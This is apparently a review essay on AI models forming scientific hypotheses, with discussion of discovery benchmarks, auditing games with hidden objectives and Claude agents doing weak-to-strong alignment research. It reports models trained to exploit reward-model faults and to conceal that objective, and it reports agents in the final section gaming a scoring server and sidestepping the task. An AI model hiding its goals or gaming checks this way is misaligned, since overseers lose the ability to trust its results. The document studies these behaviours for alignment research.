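A proposal that resembles no human paper could be a good idea that everyone missed. To test this, Zhong and colleagues asked 11 reviewers to rate 192 documents, half of them proposals and half 2026 papers, without telling them which were which. Two reviewers placed each document's chance of success in one of five ranges, and Zhong and colleagues converted the averages to a scale from 0 to 100. The proposals averaged 50, the score for a 30–50% chance, and the papers averaged 71, close to the score for 50–70%. Their average presentation scores differed by only 4 points.

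For proposals and papers that matched each other, the models' proposals scored 15 points lower than the human papers on expected success. For those that matched nothing, the gap was 26 points. Zhong and colleagues infer that the unmatched proposals are mostly weaker ideas, not missed opportunities. However, the gap widened not only because unmatched proposals scored 7.6 points lower than matched ones, but also because unmatched papers scored 3.4 points higher than matched ones. In overall rating, both groups of proposals trailed the papers by 11 points.

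The review was only partly blind. Reviewers labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, and may have marked them down for it, though they also suspected 39% of the papers. In the 2024 study, rewriting everything in one style had removed most clues to authorship. The question about success has a bigger problem. Zhong and colleagues kept results out of the five-part summaries, but reviewers also saw the abstracts, and the abstract of a finished paper often reports that the method worked. ReMoE's abstract, for example, gives the measured improvement in speed, whereas a proposal can give only a predicted one.

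Neither problem explains why the matched proposals did better than the unmatched ones, because reviewers recognised both equally often and neither group had results to report. But the reviewers belong to the same research community as the people who wrote the papers, so a familiar direction may have looked safer to them. The 7.6-point difference is also less than a third of a step on a five-step scale, and each group had only 48 proposals.

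The averages also hide large differences between models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored above the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, and came within 3 points of them overall, but it trailed them by 9 points on expected success. Since the execution study found that scores given before an idea is carried out are a poor guide to its results, the best way to settle the question would be to carry out some of the unmatched proposals.

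### The same ideas again

People who use models to generate hypotheses often rely on producing many of them. The agent in the 2024 study generated 4,000 ideas per topic, but only about 200 of those were distinct, even though the prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and asked for no repetition. The share of repeats in each new batch grew as the agent went on. Gupta and Pruthi found a milder lack of variety in the titles of AI proposals, which they compared with the titles of human papers on the same topics. They turned the titles into points in a space where similar titles lie close together, and the AI titles were spread only 76% as widely as the human ones.

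Better instructions make models' proposals much more varied. In IdeaTaste, the 2026 human papers shared only 12% to 16% of their weighted content with similar papers. When agents running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose their own direction, their proposals shared more than 80% with each other. Assigning a topic reduced this to between 38% and 48%. When agents running on another model, K2 Horizon, were given topics and could see other agents' work, their proposals were almost as varied as the human papers in machine learning systems. However, they matched very few of the ideas in those papers, so a varied set of proposals is not necessarily a good one.

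Different models' ideas also resemble one another. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired each of 11,683 published papers. They gave those earlier papers to nine models and asked for a new idea. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas started from the observation that existing lines of work were disconnected, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Combining existing approaches was the main method in 23% to 39% of the models' ideas and 5% of the human ones. The human papers more often set out to explain something, measure something or deal with a risk.

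The task encouraged recombination, so this result may not show that models prefer it. The prompt gave the models a handful of papers and told them to look for gaps across them, whereas the human authors had chosen their own starting points. The combinations were not necessarily shallow either. In an automatic rating, almost none of the ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.6 were superficial combinations, and they were slightly more specific than the human ideas about the mechanism or obstacle involved. The similarity across nine models from several companies is harder to attribute to the prompt alone. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports much the same for general creative tasks, where changes to the prompt made single ideas more unusual but the models' answers remained similar to each other. Claude agents that worked on alignment problems also tended to converge on known methods.

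Ten agents looking for an explanation of a model's behaviour may therefore not supply ten independent hypotheses, and agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right. Using several different models is a partial remedy. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that a discussion group of different models, all with equal standing, produced more varied ideas than groups of copies of one model.

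## Tests in which the true explanation is known

In a known-answer test, the experimenters choose the true explanation, hide it from the model, let the model investigate, and then compare its conclusion with the truth. The scoring doesn't depend on experts' ratings or on agreement between models, so a false explanation fails even if it is persuasive.

The test isn't fair if the model can get the answer from somewhere else, a problem that researchers call contamination. Penadés's question about bacterial DNA was nearly a known-answer test, but Co-Scientist had received a paper that contained most of the answer. One way to avoid this is to invent a world with laws that the model can't have read about.

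### A changed law of gravity

*DiscoveryWorld* (Jansen, Côté and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of this kind for AI agents. In each of its 120 tasks, an agent has to form a hypothesis, run experiments and act on the conclusion. Human scientists found the hardest tasks difficult but solvable, while the agents of 2024 failed most of the tasks. *BoxingGym* (Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) added a way to score explanations. After running experiments, an agent explains its findings to a second model that has run none. The explanation is scored on the second model's predictions, so it won't score well just by sounding good.

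*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) changes the exponents or operators in 12 well-known laws of physics to make 108 new laws, so reciting the textbook version of a law gives the wrong answer.

Suppose, for example, that the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r^1.5, whereas Newton's law has r². The agent chooses the masses and the distance, and the simulator returns the force. With simple made-up units, its first four experiments might give these results:

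| m₁ | m₂ | r | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The second result is the surprising one, because Newton's law predicts 0.0625. If the force is inversely proportional to rᵖ, quadrupling the distance divides the force by 4ᵖ. The force fell by a factor of 8, so p is 1.5. Doubling either mass doubles the force, so the hypothesis is that the force equals m₁m₂/r^1.5.

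But the force could also be m₁m₂ × (2/(3r²) + 1/(3r)), which fits all four results equally well. To decide between the two formulas, the agent needs to measure the force at a distance where they give different values. With both masses at 1 and a distance of 16, the first gives 0.0156 and the second 0.0234. An agent that stops after four experiments has a good hypothesis but has not tested it.

Zheng and colleagues placed each law in three settings. In the easiest, the agent measures the force directly, as above. In the other two, the law is part of a larger system, and the agent might see only how a body moves. It then has to work back to the force using other equations, which the prompt supplies. An answer is correct if the formula has the right form, even if its constants are slightly off. GPT-5, the best of 11 models, found 75.9% of the laws, but did much worse when a heavily changed law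 was part of a complex system:

| GPT-5's success rate | Easy laws | Medium laws | Hard laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | 90.3% | 90.3% | 87.5% |
| Simple system | 92.4% | 81.9% | 64.6% |
| Complex system | 72.9% | 63.2% | 40.3% |

Access to a programming tool raised the score of GPT-4.1, a weak model, from 5.8% to 18.9%, but slightly lowered the score of o4-mini, a stronger one. Zheng and colleagues found that strong models tended to use the tool to adjust a formula they had already chosen when they should have been looking for a different one.

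*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest NewtonBench scores, which are for smaller models. The best model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, found 66.5% of the laws. This rose to 72.1% when a program kept a record of the model's hypotheses and which results supported or contradicted each one. So a fairly small model now comes close to GPT-5's 2025 score.

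NewtonBench tells the agent which quantities matter, though, which is what critics said BACON's programmers had done for their program.

### Recalling a formula and finding a new term

An agent could also recover most of a changed law from memory but miss the change. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured these abilities separately. They collected 118 problems from current research, such as how strongly the ground shakes at different distances from an earthquake. For each, they altered the structure of a published formula, usually by adding terms, and built a simulator that follows the new version. The model starts with no data and chooses its own measurements.

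Fourteen models also had to write down the published formulas given only the names of the variables. All of them succeeded on 11 of the problems, and none succeeded on 46.

Memory helped the models recover the published part of a law. On average, they did so in 92% of the problems where every model knew the formula, and in 61% of those where none did. But they found the complete new law only 12–13% of the time, whether or not they knew the old one. In one problem, all fourteen models found the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how light weakens as it passes through an absorbing substance, but none found the complete new law.

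GPT-6 did far better than the average model, finding the complete law in 42% of all the problems. It also did so in 39% of the problems where no model knew the published formula, so its success can't depend mainly on memory. A weakness of the test is that the answers may be easy for a language model to come up with, because AI agents proposed the changes to the formulas and further screening favoured simple and physically plausible ones.

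### Good predictions with the wrong explanation

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent less help. It has 22 worlds in which particles obey unusual forces, and 11 of them are private so that future models can't learn the answers. The agent does not know which properties of the particles matter, or whether there are particles it can't see. It releases test particles, receives slightly noisy measurements of where they go, and submits both a program that predicts their motion and an explanation in words. The agent passes if the program is accurate and a language model, using an expert's marking scheme, gives the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1.

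Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and 50% with five. GPT-5.5's predictions had about a fifth of Claude's error, but it passed only 36% of the worlds in five attempts. After the fourth round of experiments, further rounds improved GPT-5.5's predictions but not its explanations. Wiemann and colleagues think it tended to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers. Another Claude model judged the explanations, but simple favouritism is unlikely because it rated GPT-5.5's explanations higher when both models had only two, four or eight rounds.

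Even the best models usually failed when a world contained something hidden, such as invisible particles or an extra dimension. They also missed a force that changed over time, because they had not taken measurements at enough different times.

Yu and colleagues found that a model's predictions can improve while its explanations get worse. On DiscoverPhysics, keeping a record of hypotheses cut Gemini 3.7 Flash's prediction error to a tenth and raised the share of worlds it passed within three attempts from 18% to 36%. But its average explanation score fell slightly, from 0.54 to 0.51.

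Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model, made claims that its own data did not support in 25% of its runs on NewtonBench, such as by misreading or inventing a result. It considered too few kinds of explanation in 17% of runs, and kept its hypothesis despite noticing evidence against it in 16%. The record of hypotheses reduced the share of runs in which it ignored contrary evidence to 9.5%, but reduced the share in which it considered too few kinds of explanation only to 15%. Reminding a model of contrary evidence seems to be easier than getting it to consider a new kind of explanation.

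Tests on scientific data give similar results. When Huang and colleagues compared two models' formulas for the same data, the formula that fitted better was also more scientifically valid only 54% of the time, barely more than chance. In one nuclear physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula predicted a peak that does not exist.

In the clearest case of prediction without explanation, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network that language models use, on simulated planetary orbits (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*). It learned to predict a planet's next position very accurately. They then fine-tuned it on a small amount of data about the forces on the planets. If the network had learned something like Newton's law, it should have generalised from this data in line with that law. But when they used a formula-finding program to describe the forces it predicted,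 the formulas were strange and changed from one sample of solar systems to the next. The network had apparently learned shortcuts for continuing an orbit that did not involve gravity.

This network was not trained on any writing about physics and could not run experiments, so its failure is weak evidence about what an agent like GPT-6 can do. It does show that a system can predict familiar cases accurately without having found the cause.

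### Models that have read only old texts

Invented worlds are much simpler than real science. Another way to avoid contamination is to train a model only on text written before a real discovery. If the model then reaches the discovery, it can't have copied it from the training text.

Later knowledge easily gets into a collection of old texts. A scanned book may have a modern introduction, or a library may have given it the wrong date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion parameters that they trained only on text from before 1931. They measured the probability it assigned to descriptions of events from different periods, which should be lower for events after 1930 if no later knowledge got in. *TypewriterLM*, a similar model with a cut-off of 1913, was tested with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. *A Language Model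 from 1913* (2026) explains that a correct answer about an event after the cut-off is a sign of leakage, but that a correct answer about an earlier event may also come from a leaked modern source.

*GPT-1900* is a more direct attempt to repeat a discovery. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, its developer trained it on 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text from before 1900. The developer then used reinforcement learning to train it to work out why the physics of the time could not explain observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal.

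This test is a good exercise in abduction, but it leaves out two of the hardest parts of the original discovery. Someone who knows the outcome has picked the important observations, whereas physicists in 1900 had many puzzles and did not know which would overturn their theories. A model can also explain why the old theory fails without reaching Einstein's 1905 idea that light consists of particles of energy. Even a model with no leaked text can therefore get help from how people choose its questions and rewards.

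### Finding a hidden objective in a language model

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game, a test with a known answer that is much closer to alignment research. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked other researchers to find it. The objective was to get high ratings from reward models, which are programs that rate a language model's answers during training, even where those ratings were wrong.

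Marks and colleagues trained a language model on invented documents that described 52 supposed faults in reward models. One was that reward models gave recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even where it didn't belong. The researchers then trained the model to exploit most of these faults and to hide its objective when asked about it. The model also began to exploit faults that it had encountered only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general objective as well as specific habits.

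Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that could examine its internals and training data all found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find it. Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access helped, and the documents about reward models made this objective unusually easy to find in the training data.

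An auditor in this game can easily stop too early. For example, the auditor might correctly report that the model puts chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong, but that finding doesn't explain the model's other odd behaviors or predict new ones.

Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the game to an agent built on Claude, with similar tools. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of its investigations. When a second agent combined the findings of many separate investigations, the success rate rose to 42%. Repeated investigations help because the agent can spend an entire investigation on the first odd behaviour it finds.

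Testing auditing on a single hidden objective can't show how well it works in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. The models do not admit to the behaviour when asked directly. An investigator agent examines each model with different sets of tools.

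The agent did best with tools that only examined the suspect model's behaviour, and the most useful of these were other language models that wrote many varied prompts for it. Tools for looking inside the network sometimes helped. Some tools worked well on their own but didn't help the agent, perhaps because it couldn't distinguish their reliable results from their unreliable ones.

Models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it were much easier to audit than models that had learned it from examples. One possible reason is that models trained on documents have read descriptions of their behaviour and can inadvertently repeat them. Models in real use are more likely to pick up bad behaviour from examples, as in emergent misalignment, so success on models trained with documents may overstate how well audits would work in practice.

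### Describing what a neuron does

Language models can also propose explanations of a network's parts. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI asked GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. GPT-4 read passages marked with how active a neuron was at each word, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. It then used only the description to guess the neuron's activity on other text. A description scored higher the more closely these guesses correlated with the real activity. More than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but most scored poorly.

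Nobody knows the true explanation of these neurons, so this is a weaker test. It checks whether a description predicts activity on particular passages, and a shallow description can do that. Suppose a neuron responds to Canadian ice hockey. If every mention of Canada in the test passages comes from a hockey report, the description "words about Canada" will get a high score. The mistake would show up only on a passage about Canada but not hockey, such as one about the Canadian parliament.

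A description can also be right about when a neuron is active but wrong about what the neuron does. Later in 2023, Jing Huang, Atticus Geiger and colleagues tested GPT-4's descriptions more strictly. Even the highest-scoring ones often failed on new text, and altering the neurons changed the model's behaviour little or not at all in the ways the descriptions implied. The "toxic persona" feature did pass this kind of test.

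Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, use similar descriptions to form hypotheses about data. Their method, HypotheSAEs, starts with a collection of texts and an outcome for each one, such as headlines and how many readers clicked on them. It has three steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder breaks the texts down into features.
2. A statistical procedure picks out the features that best predict the outcome.
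3. A language model reads texts in which a chosen feature is active and describes what they have in common.

The description is the hypothesis. One result was that headlines get more clicks when they mention surprise or shock and fewer when they ask the reader a question.

Movva and colleagues also proved how much predictive power a feature can lose when a language model puts it into words. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts that have a property and texts that don't, with outcomes scaled from 0 to 1. The S of the description and the S of the feature can differ by at most

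δ = (1 − the smaller of precision and recall) / (the smaller of the shares of texts without the feature and without the described property).

Precision is how often the feature is active when the description fits, and recall is how often the description fits when the feature is active. Suppose a feature is active in 10% of headlines and its S is 0.30. If precision is 0.90 and recall is 0.85, then δ is 0.15/0.90, or about 0.17, so the description's S is at least 0.13. A vaguer description with a precision of 0.5 would have no such guarantee.

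On three real datasets, 45 of the 60 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for the other methods. HypotheSAEs also did better on artificial datasets in which Movva and colleagues knew the right hypotheses. But both the theorem and the tests concern prediction. Headlines that mention shock might get more clicks because the word attracts readers, or because the stories are shocking. Changing the headline while keeping the story the same would help distinguish between these explanations, but HypotheSAEs does not do that.

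An alignment researcher could use the same method to predict whether a model misbehaved on each prompt in a list. This might show that mentions of fishing predict bad answers, but the researcher would still have to explain why.

### When the concept is missing

The person who plants a cause already has a concept for it. Language models can describe flattery and secret loyalty, so an auditing agent can go through a list of familiar faults until one fits. An unexpected failure in a future AI system may not be on the list, and explaining it may need a new concept, as BACON.4 needed the concept of mass.

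*UltraDiscovery* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026) comes closest to testing this. Its simulated world has five areas, each with its own machines and instruments. An introductory lesson teaches the agent that every visible object acts independently and at its own rate, which is true only in the lesson. Elsewhere, several objects in different places can belong to one hidden individual, which acts once per unit of time and takes turns among its objects. At regular intervals most of the objects stop acting, because scheduled maintenance has merged 36 of them into nine individuals. The agent has 200 actions to explain these stalls, and near the end it must predict three instrument readings after a change it has never seen.

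In each area, a local explanation is plausible, such as a shared power supply or a queue. An agent must combine evidence from several areas to tell that the same thing is happening in all of them. In the version without hints about the hidden law, eleven models rejected the lesson's rule in their notes in 46% of runs on average. No model proposed the hidden individuals or replaced the lesson's variables with better ones. In one run, Gemini 3.6 Flash attributed the stall to a threshold and ran no experiments to test this. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol ran ten experiments and corrected an error in its own notes, but then claimed more than its results supported.

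Two stronger systems, Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex, got further. Claude Fable 5.1 found better variables in five of its eight runs without hints, but neither system proposed the hidden individuals without hints.

The models still struggled when they were given the missing concept. In another version, a document told them about the hidden individuals and described the general form of the law. With the document, they ran about three times as many experiments, but on average established only one more of the world's 18 findings. Even with this help, no system predicted all three readings within 200 actions. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded once when it had 600 actions, the document and a summary of the evidence. Li and colleagues wrote a script that can collect the necessary readings in 39 actions, but they already knew where to look.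 No people have attempted the task, so nobody knows whether a good scientist would do better.

UltraDiscovery tests for hidden individuals that people invented, so even this test can't include a concept that nobody has thought of. But its method of asking for a final prediction could also be useful outside invented worlds, because researchers can check a prediction without knowing the true explanation. If an agent proposes an unfamiliar cause for a real model's behaviour, researchers can pick an untried intervention for which rival explanations imply different results, ask the agent what will happen, and then try it.

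## Claude agents on training a strong model with a weak teacher

Unlike the explanations that experimenters hide in invented worlds, the answers to open problems in alignment research are unknown, but a computer can still score attempts at some of them. One such problem is how to train an AI model when its only teacher is less capable than it is. In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic and its fellowship programme reported that a team of Claude agents had scored far higher on this problem than two of the researchers.

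### The weak-to-strong problem

Developers train chatbots partly by asking people to rate answers and rewarding the model for the kinds of answers people prefer. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code. People could not reliably judge whether the code was safe or did what the user wanted, so many of their ratings would be wrong.

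Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, studied this situation by analogy. A small model stands in for the human teacher, and a larger one for the AI system that people can't fully check:

1. Fine-tune the small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. It is the weak teacher.
2. Fine-tune the larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

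The student can end up better than its teacher because it may already have learned to recognise good answers during pre-training. The labels then only have to indicate what the task is. The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far this succeeds:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (fully supervised student's score − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the fully supervised student 80%. If the student trained on the teacher's labels is right 64.6% of the time, it has recovered 4.6 points of the 20-point gap, so its PGR is 0.23. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

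A high PGR is impressive only if simpler methods score much lower on the same models and data. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports an experiment in which a teacher answered 52.6% of general-knowledge questions correctly. A much larger student reached 86.0% after training on a random sample of the teacher's labels and 87.0% after training on correct answers. This is a PGR of 0.97 with no special method, mainly because the student could answer over 79% of the questions before training.

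When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as good as GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when they also rewarded it for being confident in its own predictions. But on the task most like the training of real chatbots, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

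Burns and colleagues point out that the analogy is probably too optimistic in two ways. A future model trained on huge amounts of human writing may easily imitate human mistakes, whereas there was no special reason for GPT-4 to be good at imitating a small model's mistakes. GPT-4 was also trained on many correct answers written by people, but no text contains answers beyond human ability.

### Nine agents and a scoring server

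In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small Qwen models, a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The main task was again to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23.

They then started nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which they call automated alignment researchers. Each agent had its own workspace, the code for the published methods and access to a forum where the agents shared their findings. The workspaces contained no correct labels, but the agents could send predictions to a server and get back a PGR as often as they liked. After five days and 800 agent-hours, the agents had reached a PGR of 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

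The problem is outcome-gradable because the server can score every attempt. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, acknowledges that the team chose the problem for this reason and that most alignment problems are much less neat. The server could calculate a PGR only because somebody had the correct labels, which people supervising a superhuman model would often lack. EleutherAI, a research group that ran similar experiments, concluded that even if a student generalises as intended, somebody has to verify it with something more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

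The comparison with people also favors the agents. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started from the researchers' code. One of the agents' simplest methods, MDL Curriculum, scored 0.68. It trains the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, then on all of them with smaller updates. The researchers had already tried training on confident labels alone. MDL Curriculum adds little to that but scored nearly three times their best result, so they could probably have done much better with more time.

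Uzunoğlu and colleagues have since made progress on the general problem. They trained a small network to judge, from the teacher's internal activations, whether a label is correct, then trained the student only on the labels the network rated most likely to be correct. On general-knowledge questions, their students did at least as well as students trained on correct answers in six of eight combinations of models, allowing for chance. But their method needs correct answers from a related dataset, and they tested it on different tasks from the agents', so it's unknown whether it would beat the agents' methods.

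The unlimited scoring probably inflates the agents' results too. Wen and colleagues admit that it turned their test set into something closer to a validation set, the data researchers use to choose between versions of a method. Burns and colleagues also checked their scores many times while developing methods, but they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

### EM Posterior: estimating the teacher's mistakes

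Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. One of them, EM Posterior, scored 0.78. It treats the teacher like a witness who is more reliable about some things than others:

1. Before any fine-tuning, ask the student which reply is better, using several wordings and both orders of the two replies. Record how strongly it prefers one reply and how much this varies.
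2. Estimate how likely the teacher is to be wrong about each example, given its confidence, the student's preference and whether the two agree. There are no correct labels to compare with, so the program looks for the error rates that would make the teacher's actual labels most probable.
3. Combine the teacher's label with the student's preference, giving the label more weight where the teacher seems reliable.
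4. Fine-tune the student on the resulting probabilities, use its new predictions to improve the estimates, and repeat.

The third step uses Bayes' rule. Suppose the student assigns a 70% chance to reply A being better, but the teacher chooses B. If the teacher is right 90% of the time on such examples, the chance that A is better drops to 0.7 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9), or about 21%. If the teacher is right only 60% of the time, the chance drops only to about 61%, so the method still favors A despite the teacher's choice.

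The main parts of this method are old. In 1979, Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate the error rates of several clinicians when nobody knows the right diagnoses. *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision* (Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag, 2022) traces a family of methods for combining unreliable labels back to that work. The agent adapted this approach to a single teacher and used the student's predictions as the second source of evidence.

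So EM Posterior is mostly a recombination, but it contains a small explanatory hypothesis that the teacher's mistakes depend on a few measurable features of each example. This hypothesis predicts which labels are wrong, and anyone with the correct labels could check those predictions. Wen and colleagues report only the PGR, which could be high even if the estimated error rates were inaccurate, because the student's own preferences might account for most of it.

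Relying on those preferences also poses a safety problem. Overruling a weak teacher makes sense if the student knows better and has the same goals, but developers may need supervision precisely because they don't know whether the student has goals of its own.

### Overlap Density: choosing which labels to use

Another method, Overlap Density, scored 0.75. It never changes the teacher's labels, but it throws half of them away. It starts with the student's internal representation of each example, in which similar examples are close together, and scores each example on four things:

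- whether a simple statistical model can predict the teacher's label from the representation
- whether the nearest examples have the same label
- how many other examples are close by
- whether the teacher is moderately uncertain, as opposed to very sure or close to guessing

The method takes a weighted sum of these scores and fine-tunes the student on the top-scoring half of the examples. The first two scores favour labels that fit how the student already organises the data.

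Wen and colleagues give this method as their example of an "alien" idea, but much of it was already in the literature. Lang and colleagues had used an older statistic to select examples whose labels match those of their neighbours. EleutherAI had tried filtering out labels that disagreed with the neighbours or with a simple statistical model, using a closely related Qwen teacher. This did worse than ordinary training on many datasets, but EleutherAI removed only about 10% of the examples and used each test separately. The agent may therefore have found a useful combination where similar attempts had failed, but the idea is not alien.

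Even the name "overlap density" was already in use. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) had proposed it to explain how students outperform their teachers. Overlap density is the share of examples that contain both an easy clue and a hard one. For example, a teacher might recognise rude replies but not factual errors. When a reply is both rude and wrong, the teacher correctly marks it as worse, and a more capable student can learn from such examples that factual errors are bad too. The student can then spot errors in polite replies, which the teacher would miss.

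This is a proper explanatory hypothesis because it predicts that students will improve more when the data contain more of these overlapping examples. Shin and colleagues tested this by varying the number of overlapping examples, and the results broadly agreed with the prediction. To find overlapping examples, they first picked out examples where the teacher had low confidence, which probably contain only hard clues, and then looked for similar examples where the teacher had high confidence.

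The agent's method does not make that comparison. An example can score well on all four of the method's measures and contain only an easy clue. The method may still select overlapping examples, perhaps because it prefers moderate uncertainty, but its PGR doesn't show that it does. The method works, but as described, only its name connects it to the explanation. One could test that connection by checking whether the selected examples contain more overlaps than the discarded ones, and whether the student improves most on examples with only hard clues.

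### Who supplied the variety?

Wen and colleagues also ran a second team of nine agents without giving them different starting points. To measure how varied the agents' ideas were, the researchers had Claude sort each one into one of eleven families, such as data filtering or self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The undirected agents quickly converged on a few families, especially self-training. According to Anthropic, they still reached almost three times the human score but improved more slowly than the directed agents and finished lower. With only one team of each kind, chance may explain part of the difference.

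The starting points were vague. Anthropic says it suggested that one agent use interpretability tools and that another reweight the data. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, quotes a third suggestion, to combine weak-to-strong supervision with "unsupervised elicitation", or drawing out what a model knows without labels. These brief suggestions were enough to keep the agents from all pursuing the same ideas, but people had to provide them. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the main question is when machines will be able to propose good research directions themselves.

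People had also done the more fundamental work of inventing the weak-to-strong problem and the PGR measure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which is mainly concerned with research errors that nobody notices, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) class this study as an early stage of automation, in which agents work towards measures that people have set. In the later stage they describe, agents would come up with ideas like weak-to-strong generalisation themselves.

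The most relevant observations about hypothesis formation come from earlier trial runs, which Wen and colleagues did not repeat at full scale. They first gave the agents a fixed sequence of steps: propose an idea, plan it, write the code, run a quick check, do the full training and analyse the results. The agents did better without prescribed steps. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, the agents could then test the assumption in a small experiment and start the full training only if it held up.

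In another trial, Claude wrote a long list of specific ideas before any experiments began. This worked much worse. The list leaned heavily towards self-training, and many ideas that sounded well founded failed when tested, as did AI proposals that Si and colleagues asked researchers to carry out. The agents seem to come up with better ideas when they can respond to results.

Wen and colleagues also prefer agents to evolutionary search, which keeps and alters the ideas with the best scores. Suppose a method fails because the updates during training grew too large. A search program that sees only the score might abandon the approach, whereas an agent can read the training log, work out what went wrong, change a setting and try again. This is abduction on a small scale, since the agent infers a likely cause from the log and tests it with a new run. But explaining why a training run failed is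 a much more familiar kind of problem than explaining why a successful method works or predicting how a model will behave in a new situation.

### Can volume replace taste?

Critics of automated research often say that models lack research taste. Anthropic replies that trying many ideas might make up for this, because agents that can run many cheap experiments may eventually find what a researcher with excellent taste would have found. Wen and colleagues add that if taste only means choosing directions that work, researchers may need diversity more than taste. The agents succeeded in many directions the team had expected to fail.

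This is plausible for problems like the one they studied. Each training run took less than two hours, and the server immediately showed whether an idea had worked, so a bad idea wasted little time. Later in the experiment, PGR kept rising while the methods became hardly any more complex, so the agents weren't improving it simply by adding more tricks.

The argument is weaker for explanations, because no server can score them. Someone has to design an experiment that distinguishes between them, which is a large part of research taste. The trial runs suggest that taste mattered even here. Agents did better when they could decide which assumption to test first and when to give up on an idea, and much of the diversity came from people.

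Wen and colleagues say that humans can still understand all the agents' methods, including any that humans would not have considered, and that checking the methods takes far less time than inventing them would have. They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results, so they suggest also training agents to make their work easy to follow.

### Other tasks and a production model

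To see whether the methods worked elsewhere, Wen and colleagues took two of them from the chat task and applied them to judging mathematical answers and computer code. They could adjust numerical settings but not the methods themselves. Anthropic gives the results:

| | PGR on mathematics | PGR on code |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' best method | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | 0.75 | below 0 |

The best method scored about twice as high on code as the best human-tuned method. These results are stronger evidence than the original 0.97 because the agents had not developed the methods on these tasks. The second method made the student worse than its teacher on code. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relies heavily on the student's unaided judgement, which is much weaker for code than for mathematics.

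They also tried EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system and data about which replies people find helpful. The best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both say that this trial used the agents' most effective method. But the technical post identifies the method used as the one that had scored 0.78, so the most effective method may never have had a production trial.

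Wen and colleagues think that EM Posterior failed because Sonnet 4's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. They had asked the model only to answer A or B, and suspect that it would have shown clearer preferences if it could reason first. This explanatory hypothesis, which they had not yet tested, is a good one because it predicts that the method will start to work if the model can reason before answering.

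Both failures fit the simple explanation that using the student's judgement to correct the teacher works only where that judgement is good. If the agents had established this while developing the methods, they could have predicted where the methods would fail. Burns and colleagues argued in 2023 that developers need to know when and why a method works before trusting it with superhuman models, and wrote that "we will not get this from strong benchmark performance alone".

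### Unwanted discoveries

The agents also found ways to get a high score without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Others exploited the scoring server, for example by repeatedly keeping whichever run scored best by chance. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used them.

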